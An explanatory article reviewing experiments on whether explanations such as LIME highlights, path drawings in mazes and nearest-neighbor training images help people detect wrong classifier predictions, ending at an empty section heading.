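# Explanation designs that help people detect wrong model predictions

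## What the reviewer is asked to do, and why feature attributions rarely help

Explainable AI is the field that develops ways to show people why a machine-learning model produced a given output. One common reason to want these explanations is that a person is often responsible for the final decision, and an explanation might help them notice which of the model's predictions are wrong. Researchers have tested this in dozens of controlled experiments. Most of the explanations helped little or not at all, and some made people more willing to accept wrong predictions, though a few designs have done better.

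### The accept-or-reject task

Suppose a birdwatcher uploads a photo of a small yellow bird with black on its head, and an image classifier labels it "Wilson's warbler". The screen also shows an explanation, such as a copy of the photo with a red glow over the parts that most influenced the classifier. The birdwatcher then has to decide whether the prediction is right.

The person in this position is the reviewer, and the yes-or-no job is the accept-or-reject task. (In some experiments the reviewer picks a final answer instead. With only two possible answers this comes to the same thing, since picking the other one rejects the prediction.) Each decision has one of four outcomes:

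| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction is correct | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| Prediction is wrong | Overreliance | Detected error |

The error-detection rate is the share of wrong predictions that reviewers reject. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct predictions that they reject. Overreliance, as a rate, is 100% minus the error-detection rate. Both kinds of mistake need counting, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error and is useless. (A statistic called sensitivity, or d′, combines the two rates to measure how well reviewers tell wrong predictions from correct ones.)

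Overall accuracy can hide how well people detect errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. One group of 60 saw only the system's overall verdict, without an explanation or the separate verdicts some other groups saw, one based on the car's photos and one on its specifications. This group rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice (error detection) and accepted the other 56.2% (overreliance). They also rejected 32.2% of the correct advice (false rejection). They made the right decision in 61.8% of cases. If they had accepted all the advice, they would have been right in 75% of cases but detected no errors.

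Many researchers therefore set a higher standard called complementary performance, which requires the person and model together to be more accurate than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same interface and the same 73%-accurate AI for several tasks. On bird photos, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so the combination was more accurate than either. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

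### How a feature attribution is made

The red glow on the bird photo is a feature attribution, one of the most common kinds of explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) defines a feature attribution as an explanation that gives every input feature, such as a pixel or a word, a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. Designers usually display the scores as a heatmap or colored words.

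A popular way to compute the scores is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. It only needs to run the model many times. Take an invented movie review: "Stunning effects, charming cast, but I left disappointed." A sentiment classifier gives it an 80% probability of being positive, which is wrong. LIME then works as follows:

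1. It treats the review as a list of words, each either present (1) or absent (0).
2. It makes thousands of altered copies by deleting random words.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy. Say the probability falls to 55% without "stunning", falls to 60% without "charming" and rises to 90% without "disappointed".
4. It gives each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original, so that copies with only a word or two missing count the most.
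5. It fits a simple model that adds up one number per word and comes as near as possible to the classifier's outputs.
6. It colors the words by those numbers. Here "stunning" gets +0.25 and "charming" +0.20, both in green, and "disappointed" gets −0.10, in red.

In symbols, with $x$ the original review, $z$ an altered copy, $z'$ its list of ones and zeros, $f$ the classifier and $g$ the simple model, LIME chooses $g$ to minimize

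$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $D$ is a distance between texts and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. A cap on the number of words with nonzero scores (ten, in most of the original experiments) keeps the result readable. For images, LIME grays out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

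A feature attribution can describe the model quite accurately. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough that they knew which features mattered, and it recovered more than 90% of those features. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. In the example, the classifier did rely on "stunning" and "charming", but the review is still negative.

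### The experimental record

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) collected 29 study-task combinations in which people made decisions with AI advice and an explanation. In 21 of them, the human-AI team did not reach complementary performance. In three, it did, but it also did when people saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, so the result can't be attributed to the explanation. One of these three showed reviewers similar training images instead of a feature attribution. In the remaining five, the team seems to have reached complementary performance because of the explanation. Going by the labels in the paper's table, 20 of the 29 entries tested some kind of feature attribution, and none of them is among the five. Fok and Weld think the five succeeded because the explanation let people verify the answer itself.

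This tally is crude because it gives small and large studies the same weight, and because a team can detect more errors without reaching complementary performance. Many early experiments also left little room for success, because the AI was far better than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51.1%, the model 87.0% and the team 74.6%. With a gap that wide, anything that makes people agree with the model more often raises the team's score, whether or not they check its predictions.

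Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, designed an experiment to remove that problem, and it has become the standard negative result. They chose test items on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. Two of the tasks were to label 50 reviews, of beers in one and books in the other, as positive or negative, and the AI was right on 84% of each set. The third was to answer 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), on which the AI scored 65% and people in a pilot scored 67%. The team recruited 1,626 crowd workers, and around 100 per condition passed the screening and finished. Workers earned more for higher accuracy, and on the reviews they could not earn the largest bonuses by simply copying the AI.

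Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's prediction with a confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanations were LIME highlights. One version colored only the words that favored the predicted label. A second also colored the words that favored the opposite label, and an adaptive version added this counterevidence only when the AI's confidence was low. In case the LIME highlights were too weak to help, the researchers also tried highlights that one of them had picked by hand. For the logic questions, where highlighting makes little sense, they wrote short rationales based on a test-preparation book.

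Every AI-assisted group was more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but no explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing the prediction with its confidence score. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, people with the prediction and confidence scored 89%, and people who also saw highlights for the predicted label scored 88%. Hand-picked highlights did no better than automatic ones, although participants tended to rate them as more useful.

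The averages combine two effects that roughly cancel out. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining only the predicted answer made people agree with the AI more often, which raised their accuracy when it was right and lowered it when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, the same kind of highlight raised accuracy by 5% over showing only the AI's confidence when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to people, so participants learned to distrust it. That is plausible, but there is little evidence on wrong predictions, since an AI with 84% accuracy makes only eight mistakes on 50 reviews. The participants' comments fit the overall pattern. In a coded sample, 29 people described using the explanations to read faster and 17 to check the AI's reasoning.

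Later, larger syntheses are slightly more favorable to explanations but don't overturn the earlier findings. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, compared AI advice with and without explanations across 7,706 participants. Explanations raised accuracy by only 0.09 standard deviations. The gain was 0.05 and no longer statistically significant in the studies with the soundest methods, and 0.28 in those with the weakest. Feature attributions raised accuracy by 0.11, slightly more than similar examples or "what would have to change" explanations, but the differences between types were not significant.

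*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated meta-analysis of 420 papers on generative AI, reports the most favorable recent result for explanations. People working with AI again did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. This time, the gains over people alone were larger in studies where the AI gave an explanation. The analysis is exploratory, and explanations would also produce such gains if they simply made people follow a good AI more often.

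The used-car experiment that Mishra and colleagues ran in 2026, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1, shows how that can happen. Averaged over the groups with and without the partial verdicts, adding a written explanation raised the acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change well within what chance could produce. Total accuracy rose significantly, so a paper that reported only accuracy could have presented this as a success for explanations, even though error detection did not improve. These explanations were written arguments, not attributions, but the same pattern appeared with the beer reviews.

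People's opinions of explanations are also an unreliable guide to which ones help. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) gave 136 people a reading-comprehension task in which half of the AI's answers were wrong. Participants who trusted the AI more and liked its explanations more tended to perform worse. People gave the lowest ratings to highlights from a method called integrated gradients, but the group that saw them scored highest. The differences in score between groups were not statistically significant.

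The main evidence that explanations do help comes from medicine. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, includes 34 studies that measured clinicians' decisions. Of these, 23 reported better diagnostic performance and four found no change. Some of the gains come from the AI and the explanation combined, such as a rise from 82.5% to 88.5% in neurosurgical diagnosis with AI assistance that included a heatmap. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, from 2025, better isolates the effect of explanations. The 76 dermatologists in the study averaged 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added, though only 34 of them improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Specialists can probably do more with an explanation than crowd workers can, and the negative results come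 largely from studies of crowd workers.

### Why an accurate account of the model does not expose its mistakes

An attribution describes how the model reached its prediction, but the reviewer needs to know whether the prediction is true. A model can reach a false prediction through plausible reasoning, which Fok and Weld label "plausible but wrong", or a true one through faulty reasoning, which they label "right for the wrong reason".

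A model can make a wrong prediction from sensible-looking features. Suppose the yellow bird is really a hooded warbler. Both species have black on the head, but a hooded warbler's black extends over the throat, where a Wilson's warbler is yellow. A heatmap that highlights the head fits either species. It shows the reviewer where to look but not what to look for. In a real case from the original LIME paper, an image classifier labeled an acoustic guitar as an electric one, and LIME highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues took this as evidence that the classifier was at least behaving reasonably. But for a reviewer deciding whether to accept that label, the same highlight is a reason to accept a mistake.

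A correct prediction can also rest on absurd features. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism", with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. In the training data, 99% of the messages that contained "Posting" belonged to the atheism group. Relying on that word is a real flaw in the classifier, but a reviewer who rejected a prediction because of it would nearly always have rejected a correct label. A reviewer who becomes suspicious also still has to work out the right answer from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

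This also explains why attributions can look useful in demonstrations. In the best-known one, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 27 graduate students ten predictions, first without and then with LIME's highlights. The number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The highlights helped the students judge the model, but they would have been less useful for judging individual predictions. The ten images contained one husky on snow, which the classifier called a wolf, and one wolf without snow. If half the animals were wolves, four of the five "wolf" predictions that rested on snow were correct, so rejecting every prediction with highlighted snow would have caught one error and rejected four correct predictions.

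A simpler obstacle, at least for text, is that an explanation may add little to what people already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes earlier experiments to estimate how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from the explanation beyond what people already knew. For sentiment classification, the gain was almost zero, presumably because people could already read the highlighted words in the review. For spotting deceptive texts, where unaided people often do little better than guessing, all three explanations in the reanalysis improved people's decisions.

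## Deciding whether an explanation can make checking cheaper than solving

Before choosing an explanation, a designer should find out whether one could make checking a prediction easier than solving the task. Explanations help most when an answer is hard to find but easy to confirm. If a reviewer can only check a prediction by working out the answer from scratch, an explanation saves no effort, and the reviewer will be tempted to accept the prediction without checking it.

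### Hard to solve, easy to check

Fok and Weld built their theory around the difference between checking an answer and solving the problem. They argue that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and they compare useful explanations to what computer scientists call certificates.

A certificate is a piece of evidence that makes an answer quick to confirm. Suppose a drawing has 50 dots, with 100 lines connecting some of them, and we want to know whether every dot can be colored red, green or blue so that no line joins two dots of the same color. There are $3^{50}$ possible colorings, or about 700 billion trillion, far too many to try one by one. But anyone given a coloring that works can confirm it by checking each of the 100 lines once, so the coloring is a certificate for the answer "yes". This puzzle belongs to a family called NP-complete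 problems. For all of them, the work of checking a proposed solution grows modestly with the size of the problem, while the work of finding one probably grows exponentially.

Fok and Weld's closest example from research on explanations is a maze. An AI system says that a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and a person has to accept or reject that answer. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the system or solve the maze. If the system also draws its path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, and then only has to solve the mazes where the system failed. (The analogy is loose, since a computer can solve an ordinary maze quickly. What counts here is the effort a person needs.)

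Even a poor system could be useful if its explanations always let people tell whether its answer is right. Fok and Weld imagine such a system, an image classifier that is right only 10% of the time. A person who is 80% accurate alone would accept the correct 10% and solve the other 90% unaided, for a total accuracy of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%. A person who is 50% accurate alone would reach only 55%. Both would detect every error, but they would still have to find the right answers themselves.

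### Checks that cover only part of the question

Some explanations can confirm one answer but not its opposite. In a maze, a legal path to the exit proves that the exit is reachable, but no drawn path can support the answer that it is unreachable. A path that runs through a wall proves only that this path fails. Another path may exist, so a reviewer who rejects every answer that comes with a broken path will sometimes reject a correct one.

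Questions about which option is best are harder to check. Fok and Weld describe a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the exit closest to the start by path length. The system names one exit and draws a path to it. They conjecture that this would not help much, because the drawing shows nothing about the other two exits, but that showing the shortest paths to all three would. They tested neither conjecture. Showing three paths helps only if the reviewer has some reason to believe that each is the shortest to its exit, because a drawn path shows only that an exit is *at most* that far away. If the system missed a shortcut to one of the other exits, the reviewer would compare three valid paths and still confirm the wrong answer.

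A partial explanation can also help. Fok and Weld suggest that highlighting 90% of a path might make checking easy enough to improve decisions. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* offers some related evidence from two experiments, one on finding shortest paths in graphs (264 people) and one on correcting spelling and grammar (210 people). People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none. They accepted fewer still with full explanations, even though leaving reviewers something to work out might be expected to make them think harder.

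Fok and Weld claim that an explanation's faithfulness matters little for a single decision. Suppose a system guesses the exit of a maze, and a separate program then draws a path to it. A legal path shows that the exit is reachable, even though the system didn't use that path to find its answer. Conversely, a list of all the weights in a large linear model is perfectly faithful but useless for checking one prediction. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn a system's strengths and weaknesses over time, and that auditors and developers need them for other reasons.

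### When a check is worth the effort

Even when a quick check is possible, people may not bother. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that reviewers weigh the benefits of checking against its costs. They tested the idea in five experiments, which Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes for general readers. In a simplified form, the model says that a reviewer checks a prediction when

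$$(p_{\text{check}} - p_{\text{accept}}) \times R > E$$

Here $p_{\text{check}}$ is the chance of being right after checking, $p_{\text{accept}}$ is the chance of being right after accepting the prediction without checking, $R$ is the reward for being right, and $E$ is the extra effort, measured in the same units as the reward.

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and checking raises the reviewer's accuracy to 95%. If a right answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 cents. If a right answer earns 1 cent, checking is worth 0.15 cents. The maze participants earned $4 for about 20 minutes. At that rate, 7.5 cents pays for about 22 seconds of effort, and 0.15 cents pays for less than half a second.

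An explanation can make checking more worthwhile by making it quicker, which lowers $E$, or more reliable, which raises $p_{\text{check}}$. A more accurate AI makes checking less worthwhile. If the AI is right 98% of the time and checking raises that to 99.5%, the check is worth only 0.75 cents at the 50-cent reward.

Vasconcelos and colleagues think the model accounts for many of the earlier null results. Judging whether a review is positive is so easy that highlights save almost no effort. At the other extreme, a written rationale for a law-school logic question can be as hard to follow as the question is to answer. In both cases the explanation barely changes $E$.

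The model is hard to refute, though, because neither the reward nor the effort is directly observable. Most of the maze participants received no bonus for correct answers, so if $R$ were only money, none of them should have checked anything. Many did, so $R$ must include other motives, like wanting to do well or enjoying mazes. A model with two flexible quantities can fit almost any single result. The experiments provided a more informative test by changing one quantity at a time and seeing whether behavior moved in the predicted direction.

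### Five experiments with mazes

The studies involved 731 online workers. Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to pick the one connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. When the suggestion was wrong, the explanation showed a path that went through a wall. Participants first practiced with feedback, then did the test mazes without it.

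The first study used mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. Half of the 340 participants saw only the suggested exit, while the other half also saw the path highlighted on the maze. A second study added 170 people who got the path as written directions ("left, up, right…") beside the maze. The directions give the same information as the highlighted path, but the reader has to follow them word by word while keeping their place.

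The table shows the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in the first condition divided by the odds in the second. These ratios are converted from the studies' regression estimates, assuming the estimates use the log-odds scale, as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes. For example, if a person would accept 20% of wrong suggestions with highlights, an odds ratio of 5.7 means they would accept about 59% without them.

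| Maze size | Conditions compared | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | No explanation vs. highlighted path | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| Medium | No explanation vs. highlighted path | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| Large | No explanation vs. highlighted path | 5.7 | 2.4 to 15.8 |
| Medium | Written directions vs. highlighted path | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16.1 |
| Large | Written directions vs. highlighted path | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13.1 |
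| Large | 1-cent vs. 50-cent bonus | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |

On large mazes, highlights clearly reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, raised overall accuracy. Written directions did no better than showing the suggestion alone at any maze size, which fits the idea that an explanation helps only if using it is easier than doing the task.

The safest reading is that the benefit of highlights is well established for large mazes and unknown for small and medium ones. The researchers predicted that highlights would make no difference on small mazes and counted this prediction as confirmed, but the interval is wide enough to include a large effect in either direction. Without explanations, people already rarely accepted wrong suggestions on small mazes (the odds were about 50 times higher on medium ones), so there was little overreliance for highlights to reduce. For medium mazes, the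 researchers predicted a benefit but did not find a clear one, though the estimate is in the predicted direction.

The third study tested displays meant to make the AI's mistakes impossible to miss. In one version, the highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall. In another, it continued past the wall but turned from red to blue. Nobody who saw the color change accepted a wrong suggestion, so overreliance was 0%. But only 15 people saw this display, with about three wrong suggestions each. With so few decisions, a true overreliance rate of several percent would often produce no acceptances. The display also depends on software that can tell when a path crosses a wall, and a system with that ability could withhold the answer or try again. The result is therefore better evidence that people will reject obvious errors than that this design would be useful in practice.

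The fourth study varied the reward. Its 114 participants worked on large mazes, with a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The higher bonus reduced overreliance, as the last row of the table shows. Highlights helped again, with an odds ratio of about 12 (interval 5.6 to 28.8). This makes the large-maze result the best replicated of the set.

The last study measured how much 76 people would pay for an explanation. They could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for doing it with an explanation as well. The first offer with an explanation was 50 credits. The next offer fell to 25 if the person accepted and rose to 75 if they declined. After five such choices, the study used the gap between 100 and the final offer as the price the person put on the explanation. People gave up about 17 more credits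 for highlights on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions. On medium mazes 100 credits were worth 10 cents, so the 19-credit difference was about 2 cents per maze. People valued highlights on medium mazes even though the first study had not shown that they clearly reduced errors there. They may have been paying for saved effort more than for accuracy.

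### How far the maze results carry over

Mazes suit this kind of test unusually well because they need no expertise and each has a definite answer that a patient person can find. The explanations were also ideal, because every wrong suggestion came with a visible error. A path through a wall doesn't necessarily mean the exit is wrong, but in these experiments it always did, and participants could learn this during practice. Real models often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible, like the head markings in the warbler example. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI that developers have few techniques that make verification much easier than doing the task, adding, "Maybe we need to build some."

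The team had first run two studies on a more realistic task, in which participants answered questions about Wikipedia text. The text was one paragraph long in the easy version and five in the hard one, and the explanation highlighted the answer. The effects looked small, and the team stopped both studies early. Many participants wrote that they had skimmed the text or searched for key words, so five paragraphs were probably too few to make the answer hard to find. Fok and Weld use factual questions with a trusted source as a leading example of a checkable task, but if the source is short, such questions are easy to solve as well as to check.

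A different kind of difficulty produces what looks like the opposite pattern. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from five options, including physician and surgeon. A classifier suggested an answer, and about half of the participants also saw LIME highlights of the words that counted for and against it. The researchers measured how difficult each biography was by how much people disagreed about it when they had no AI help:

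$$d = 1 - \frac{a - 0.2}{0.8}$$

where $a$ is the share of people who gave the most common answer. If everyone agrees, $d$ is 0. If the answers are spread evenly over the five professions, $a$ is 0.2 and $d$ is 1. A biography on which 80% agree scores 0.25.

Highlights led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions on easy biographies. The benefit shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies people accepted more wrong suggestions with highlights than without. The evidence is moderate. It comes from 14 biographies, and although the change in acceptance with difficulty was statistically significant, the corresponding change in accuracy was not.

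The two sets of results are partly compatible, because "hard" means different things in them. A large maze takes more effort than a small one, but its answer is just as definite. The biographies all took about the same effort to read, and the hard ones were those where more than one profession seemed plausible. Someone torn between "physician" and "surgeon" has no clear answer to compare the suggestion with, and colored words do not supply one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that explanations in such cases should add information from the field, such as relevant medical literature. The benefit on easy biographies, which Zhang and colleagues had not expected, is harder to reconcile with the cost-benefit model, because that model predicts little gain when people can do the task almost as quickly themselves.

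### Placing a task on the scale

Psychologists who study groups have long drawn a similar distinction. In work that Fok and Weld draw on, Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis found that on mathematical problems, a group needed only one member with the right answer, provided that this member could demonstrate it to the others. For that to work, the problem must contain enough information to settle the answer, and the others must know enough to recognize a correct solution. The same conditions help to place a task on a scale from uncheckable to cheaply checkable:

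1. **Ask whether the available information settles the answer.** Predicting whether someone will reoffend fails here. Two people with identical records can go on to behave differently, so no explanation can show a reviewer which prediction will come true. Such a task belongs at the uncheckable end, and a designer should not expect an explanation to reveal individual errors.

2. **Find out whether reviewers recognize a right answer.** Give a few dozen cases with known answers to the intended reviewers, without AI help and with plenty of time. If they disagree with each other, the task resembles the hard biographies, and an explanation will have to bring in outside knowledge. If they agree on wrong answers, they need training first. Agreement alone is not enough, because a biography with an obvious but wrong answer counts as "easy" on Zhang and colleagues' score.

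3. **Write down what would prove each possible answer.** If evidence can confirm "yes" but not "no", the task is checkable on one side only, and reviewers will need another way to handle the other answer. If the question asks for the best option, the explanation has to cover the alternatives too.

4. **Time the check against the task.** Make a few ideal explanations by hand, for both correct and wrong predictions, and compare how long reviewers take to check them with how long they take to solve the cases alone. If the two times are similar, as they probably were with five paragraphs of Wikipedia, even a perfect explanation has little to offer. If checking is much faster and reviewers still catch the errors, the task sits near the large mazes, at the cheaply checkable end.

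5. **Compare the remaining effort with what reviewers stand to gain.** A 20-second check may be trivial for a doctor with one difficult case and too expensive for a moderator with a thousand posts. If it costs too much, the designer can shorten the check further or reserve it for the predictions where a mistake would do the most harm.

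## Showing similar training examples

Nearest-neighbor explanations show the reviewer the input next to a few exemplars, which are labeled training images that resemble it. They rely on the reviewer's ability to compare photos, which almost anyone can do, even though most people can't name a warbler from memory. Unlike a heatmap, photos of real Wilson's warblers show a birdwatcher what to look for, so the birdwatcher may be able to check the label without a field guide.

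Experiments in classifying everyday objects, dogs, birds and short biographies suggest that showing reviewers similar training examples can help them detect wrong predictions. It can also make them worse at this, and the effect depends heavily on which classes the examples come from.

### Building the display

Comparing photos pixel by pixel doesn't work well, because the same bird in a new pose produces very different pixels. Designers instead compare the numbers that the classifier computes internally for each photo. The usual procedure has five steps:

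1. Run every labeled training image through the classifier and save the numbers from one of its last layers. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, produces 2,048 numbers for each square of a 7 × 7 grid laid over the image. Averaging over the 49 squares leaves one list of 2,048 numbers, called a feature vector.
2. Compute the feature vector of the input in the same way.
3. Decide which classes the exemplars may come from.
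4. Measure the distance from the input to every eligible training image.
5. Show the images with the smallest distances, along with their labels.

The usual distance is the ordinary straight-line one. With $f_i(x)$ for the $i$-th number in the feature vector of the input $x$, and $f_i(t)$ for the same number in a training image $t$, it is

$$d(x,t) = \sqrt{\sum_i \bigl(f_i(x) - f_i(t)\bigr)^2}$$

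If the vectors had only three numbers and the input's vector were (0.9, 0.8, 0.1), a training image with the vector (0.8, 0.8, 0.2) would be at distance 0.14 and one with (0.9, 0.1, 0.7) would be at distance 0.92. The reviewer would therefore see the first image.

A small distance means that two photos are similar by the classifier's measure, but a person may disagree. The display is useful because it exposes that disagreement. For example, if the classifier's numbers barely reflect throat color, the software may retrieve yellow-throated birds for a black-throated input, and the reviewer can see the mismatch.

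The designer also has to choose the layer, the number of exemplars and the information to print beside them. But the choice in step 3 has the largest consequences:

| Exemplars come from | What the reviewer can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted class only | Compare the input with the best matches for the predicted label | Rival labels stay out of sight |
| The whole training set | See the true labels of the most similar cases, and whether the model got them right | The closest cases may all carry the same wrong label |
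| Each of the most probable classes | Compare the predicted label with its rivals | The right label may still be missing |

The closest exemplars are also not necessarily the most informative. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) proposes choosing images that are more typical of the predicted class, even if they are less similar to the input. On 100 test images, its exemplars averaged a distance of 6.87 from the input, compared with 4.92 for ordinary nearest neighbors. Choosing typical images is sensible because a typical member of the wrong class should be easier to recognize as a mismatch than an unusual one that resembles the input.

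### Three neighbors against heatmaps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, tested showing people similar training images from the predicted class. They gave the accept-or-reject task to 320 lay users. Of these, 161 judged photos from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes of objects and animals, and 159 judged photos of 120 dog breeds. Each person judged 30 photos, all with the same kind of display.

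Everyone saw the predicted label and the classifier's confidence score. One group saw nothing more, and one also saw the three nearest neighbors. The other three groups each saw a different heatmap:

- GradCAM uses the classifier's last convolutional layer to work out which regions raised the score of the predicted label.
- Extremal Perturbation searches for the small area of the photo that best supports the predicted label.
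- The salient-object map comes from a separate network that marks the most prominent object and has no information about the classifier.

The classifier labeled a third of the photos correctly and made ordinary mistakes on another third. The last third were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered almost invisibly to make the classifier fail. In the table, overall accuracy covers all three kinds, while the error-detection rates cover only the ordinary mistakes.

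| Display | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dogs | Errors detected, ImageNet | Errors detected, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 41.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% | 59.4% | 39.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% | 60.3% | 32.5% |
| Salient-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% | 60.4% | 46.2% |
| Three nearest neighbors | 76.1% | 57.2% | 63.3% | 33.0% |

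On ImageNet, the neighbors did best. Their advantage over GradCAM and the salient-object map was statistically significant, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report a significant advantage over the confidence score alone. The gain in error detection on ordinary photos was also small, at 2.5 percentage points. However, every group saw a short definition of the predicted label and three random photos of that class before each question, so the gain reflects what similar examples add to random ones. Similar examples might help more where reviewers would otherwise see no examples.

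The classifier labeled one photo of a bee-eater, a colorful bird, as a lorikeet. The lorikeets retrieved as neighbors all had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so the mistake was easy to see. Neighbors also helped people accept correct predictions that looked doubtful. When the classifier correctly identified some partly hidden African hunting dogs, close-ups of the same species helped people confirm the label.

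On dogs, the neighbors and Extremal Perturbation both made people significantly less accurate than the confidence score alone. People who saw neighbors accepted 67% of the ordinary mistakes, up from 58%. The salient-object map did best at exposing mistakes, even though it carries no information about the classifier. Its users simply rejected more predictions of every kind. In fact, since two thirds of the predictions were wrong, someone who rejected everything would have scored about 67%, higher than any group's average on dogs. (When the researchers reweighted the results for ordinary photos to match the normal mix of easy and hard cases, the neighbors came out best on dogs too, because most predictions are then correct and accepting them pays off.)

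The researchers repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning experts. The six who used neighbors averaged 76.7%, and the five who used GradCAM averaged 68.0%. This fits the result for lay users but adds little to it, because even if all 330 decisions were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time. The participants were also experts in classifiers, not necessarily in the things they were identifying.

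### Why neighbors from one class can mislead

The results for dogs point to a general problem with taking every example from the predicted class. When the prediction is wrong, the software picks the images in the wrong class that look most like the input. Among similar breeds or species, it will usually find some convincing ones. In the dog experiment, people had to tell mountain dogs from Gordon setters, and both have black and tan coats. In an earlier experiment on birds, reviewers who saw only similar images from the predicted species accepted 81.5% of wrong predictions.

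The reviewer sees a good match but cannot tell that another species would match better. Fok and Weld's maze with three exits has the same problem.

*PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed a remedy called probable-class nearest neighbors, which shows the nearest training example from each of the classifier's five most probable classes. The reviewer still sees five photos, but of five different species. If a bird labeled "Caspian tern" looks more like the bird in one of the other four photos, the reviewer has a reason to reject the label.

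The team tested this on 60 lay volunteers from their own institution. Of these, 33 saw five neighbors from the predicted species, and 27 saw one neighbor from each of the top five species. Each volunteer judged 30 bird photos from a pool in which half of the predictions were wrong.

| | Five from the predicted species | One from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
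| Correct predictions accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Overall accuracy | 54.55% | 64.58% |

The error-detection rate more than doubled, but so did the false-rejection rate, from 9% to 20%. Some of the improvement therefore comes from people being more willing to reject any prediction, though they also seem to have become better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, since sensitivity (d′) calculated from these percentages rises from about 0.6 to 0.8. The additional false rejections would matter much more in normal use, where this classifier is wrong only about 11% of the time, than in a test with equal numbers of right and wrong predictions.

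The study also had no group that saw the prediction without examples, so although showing five species worked better than showing one, we don't know whether it works better than no explanation. If neighbors from a single species make people worse at this task, as they did with dogs, part of the improvement may come from avoiding that harm. Even with five species, reviewers accepted half of the wrong predictions.

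A reviewer can only pick the right species if the display includes it. The bird classifier's top prediction was correct for 85.9% of test photos, and its top five predictions included the right species for 97.5%. So when the top prediction was wrong, the right species was in the top five about 82% of the time. A designer can calculate this figure for any classifier with labeled test data before running a user study. If it is low, the display will often omit the right answer when the top prediction is wrong.

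The same comparisons can also correct the classifier's predictions. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second network to estimate whether two photos show the same species, then multiplied its score for each probable class by the classifier's score for that class. Re-ranking the labels by this product raised accuracy on birds from 85.8% to 88.6%. The volunteers judged the re-ranked predictions, so the software had already removed some of the errors that comparing photos can reveal.

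### Neighbors that reveal the model's past mistakes

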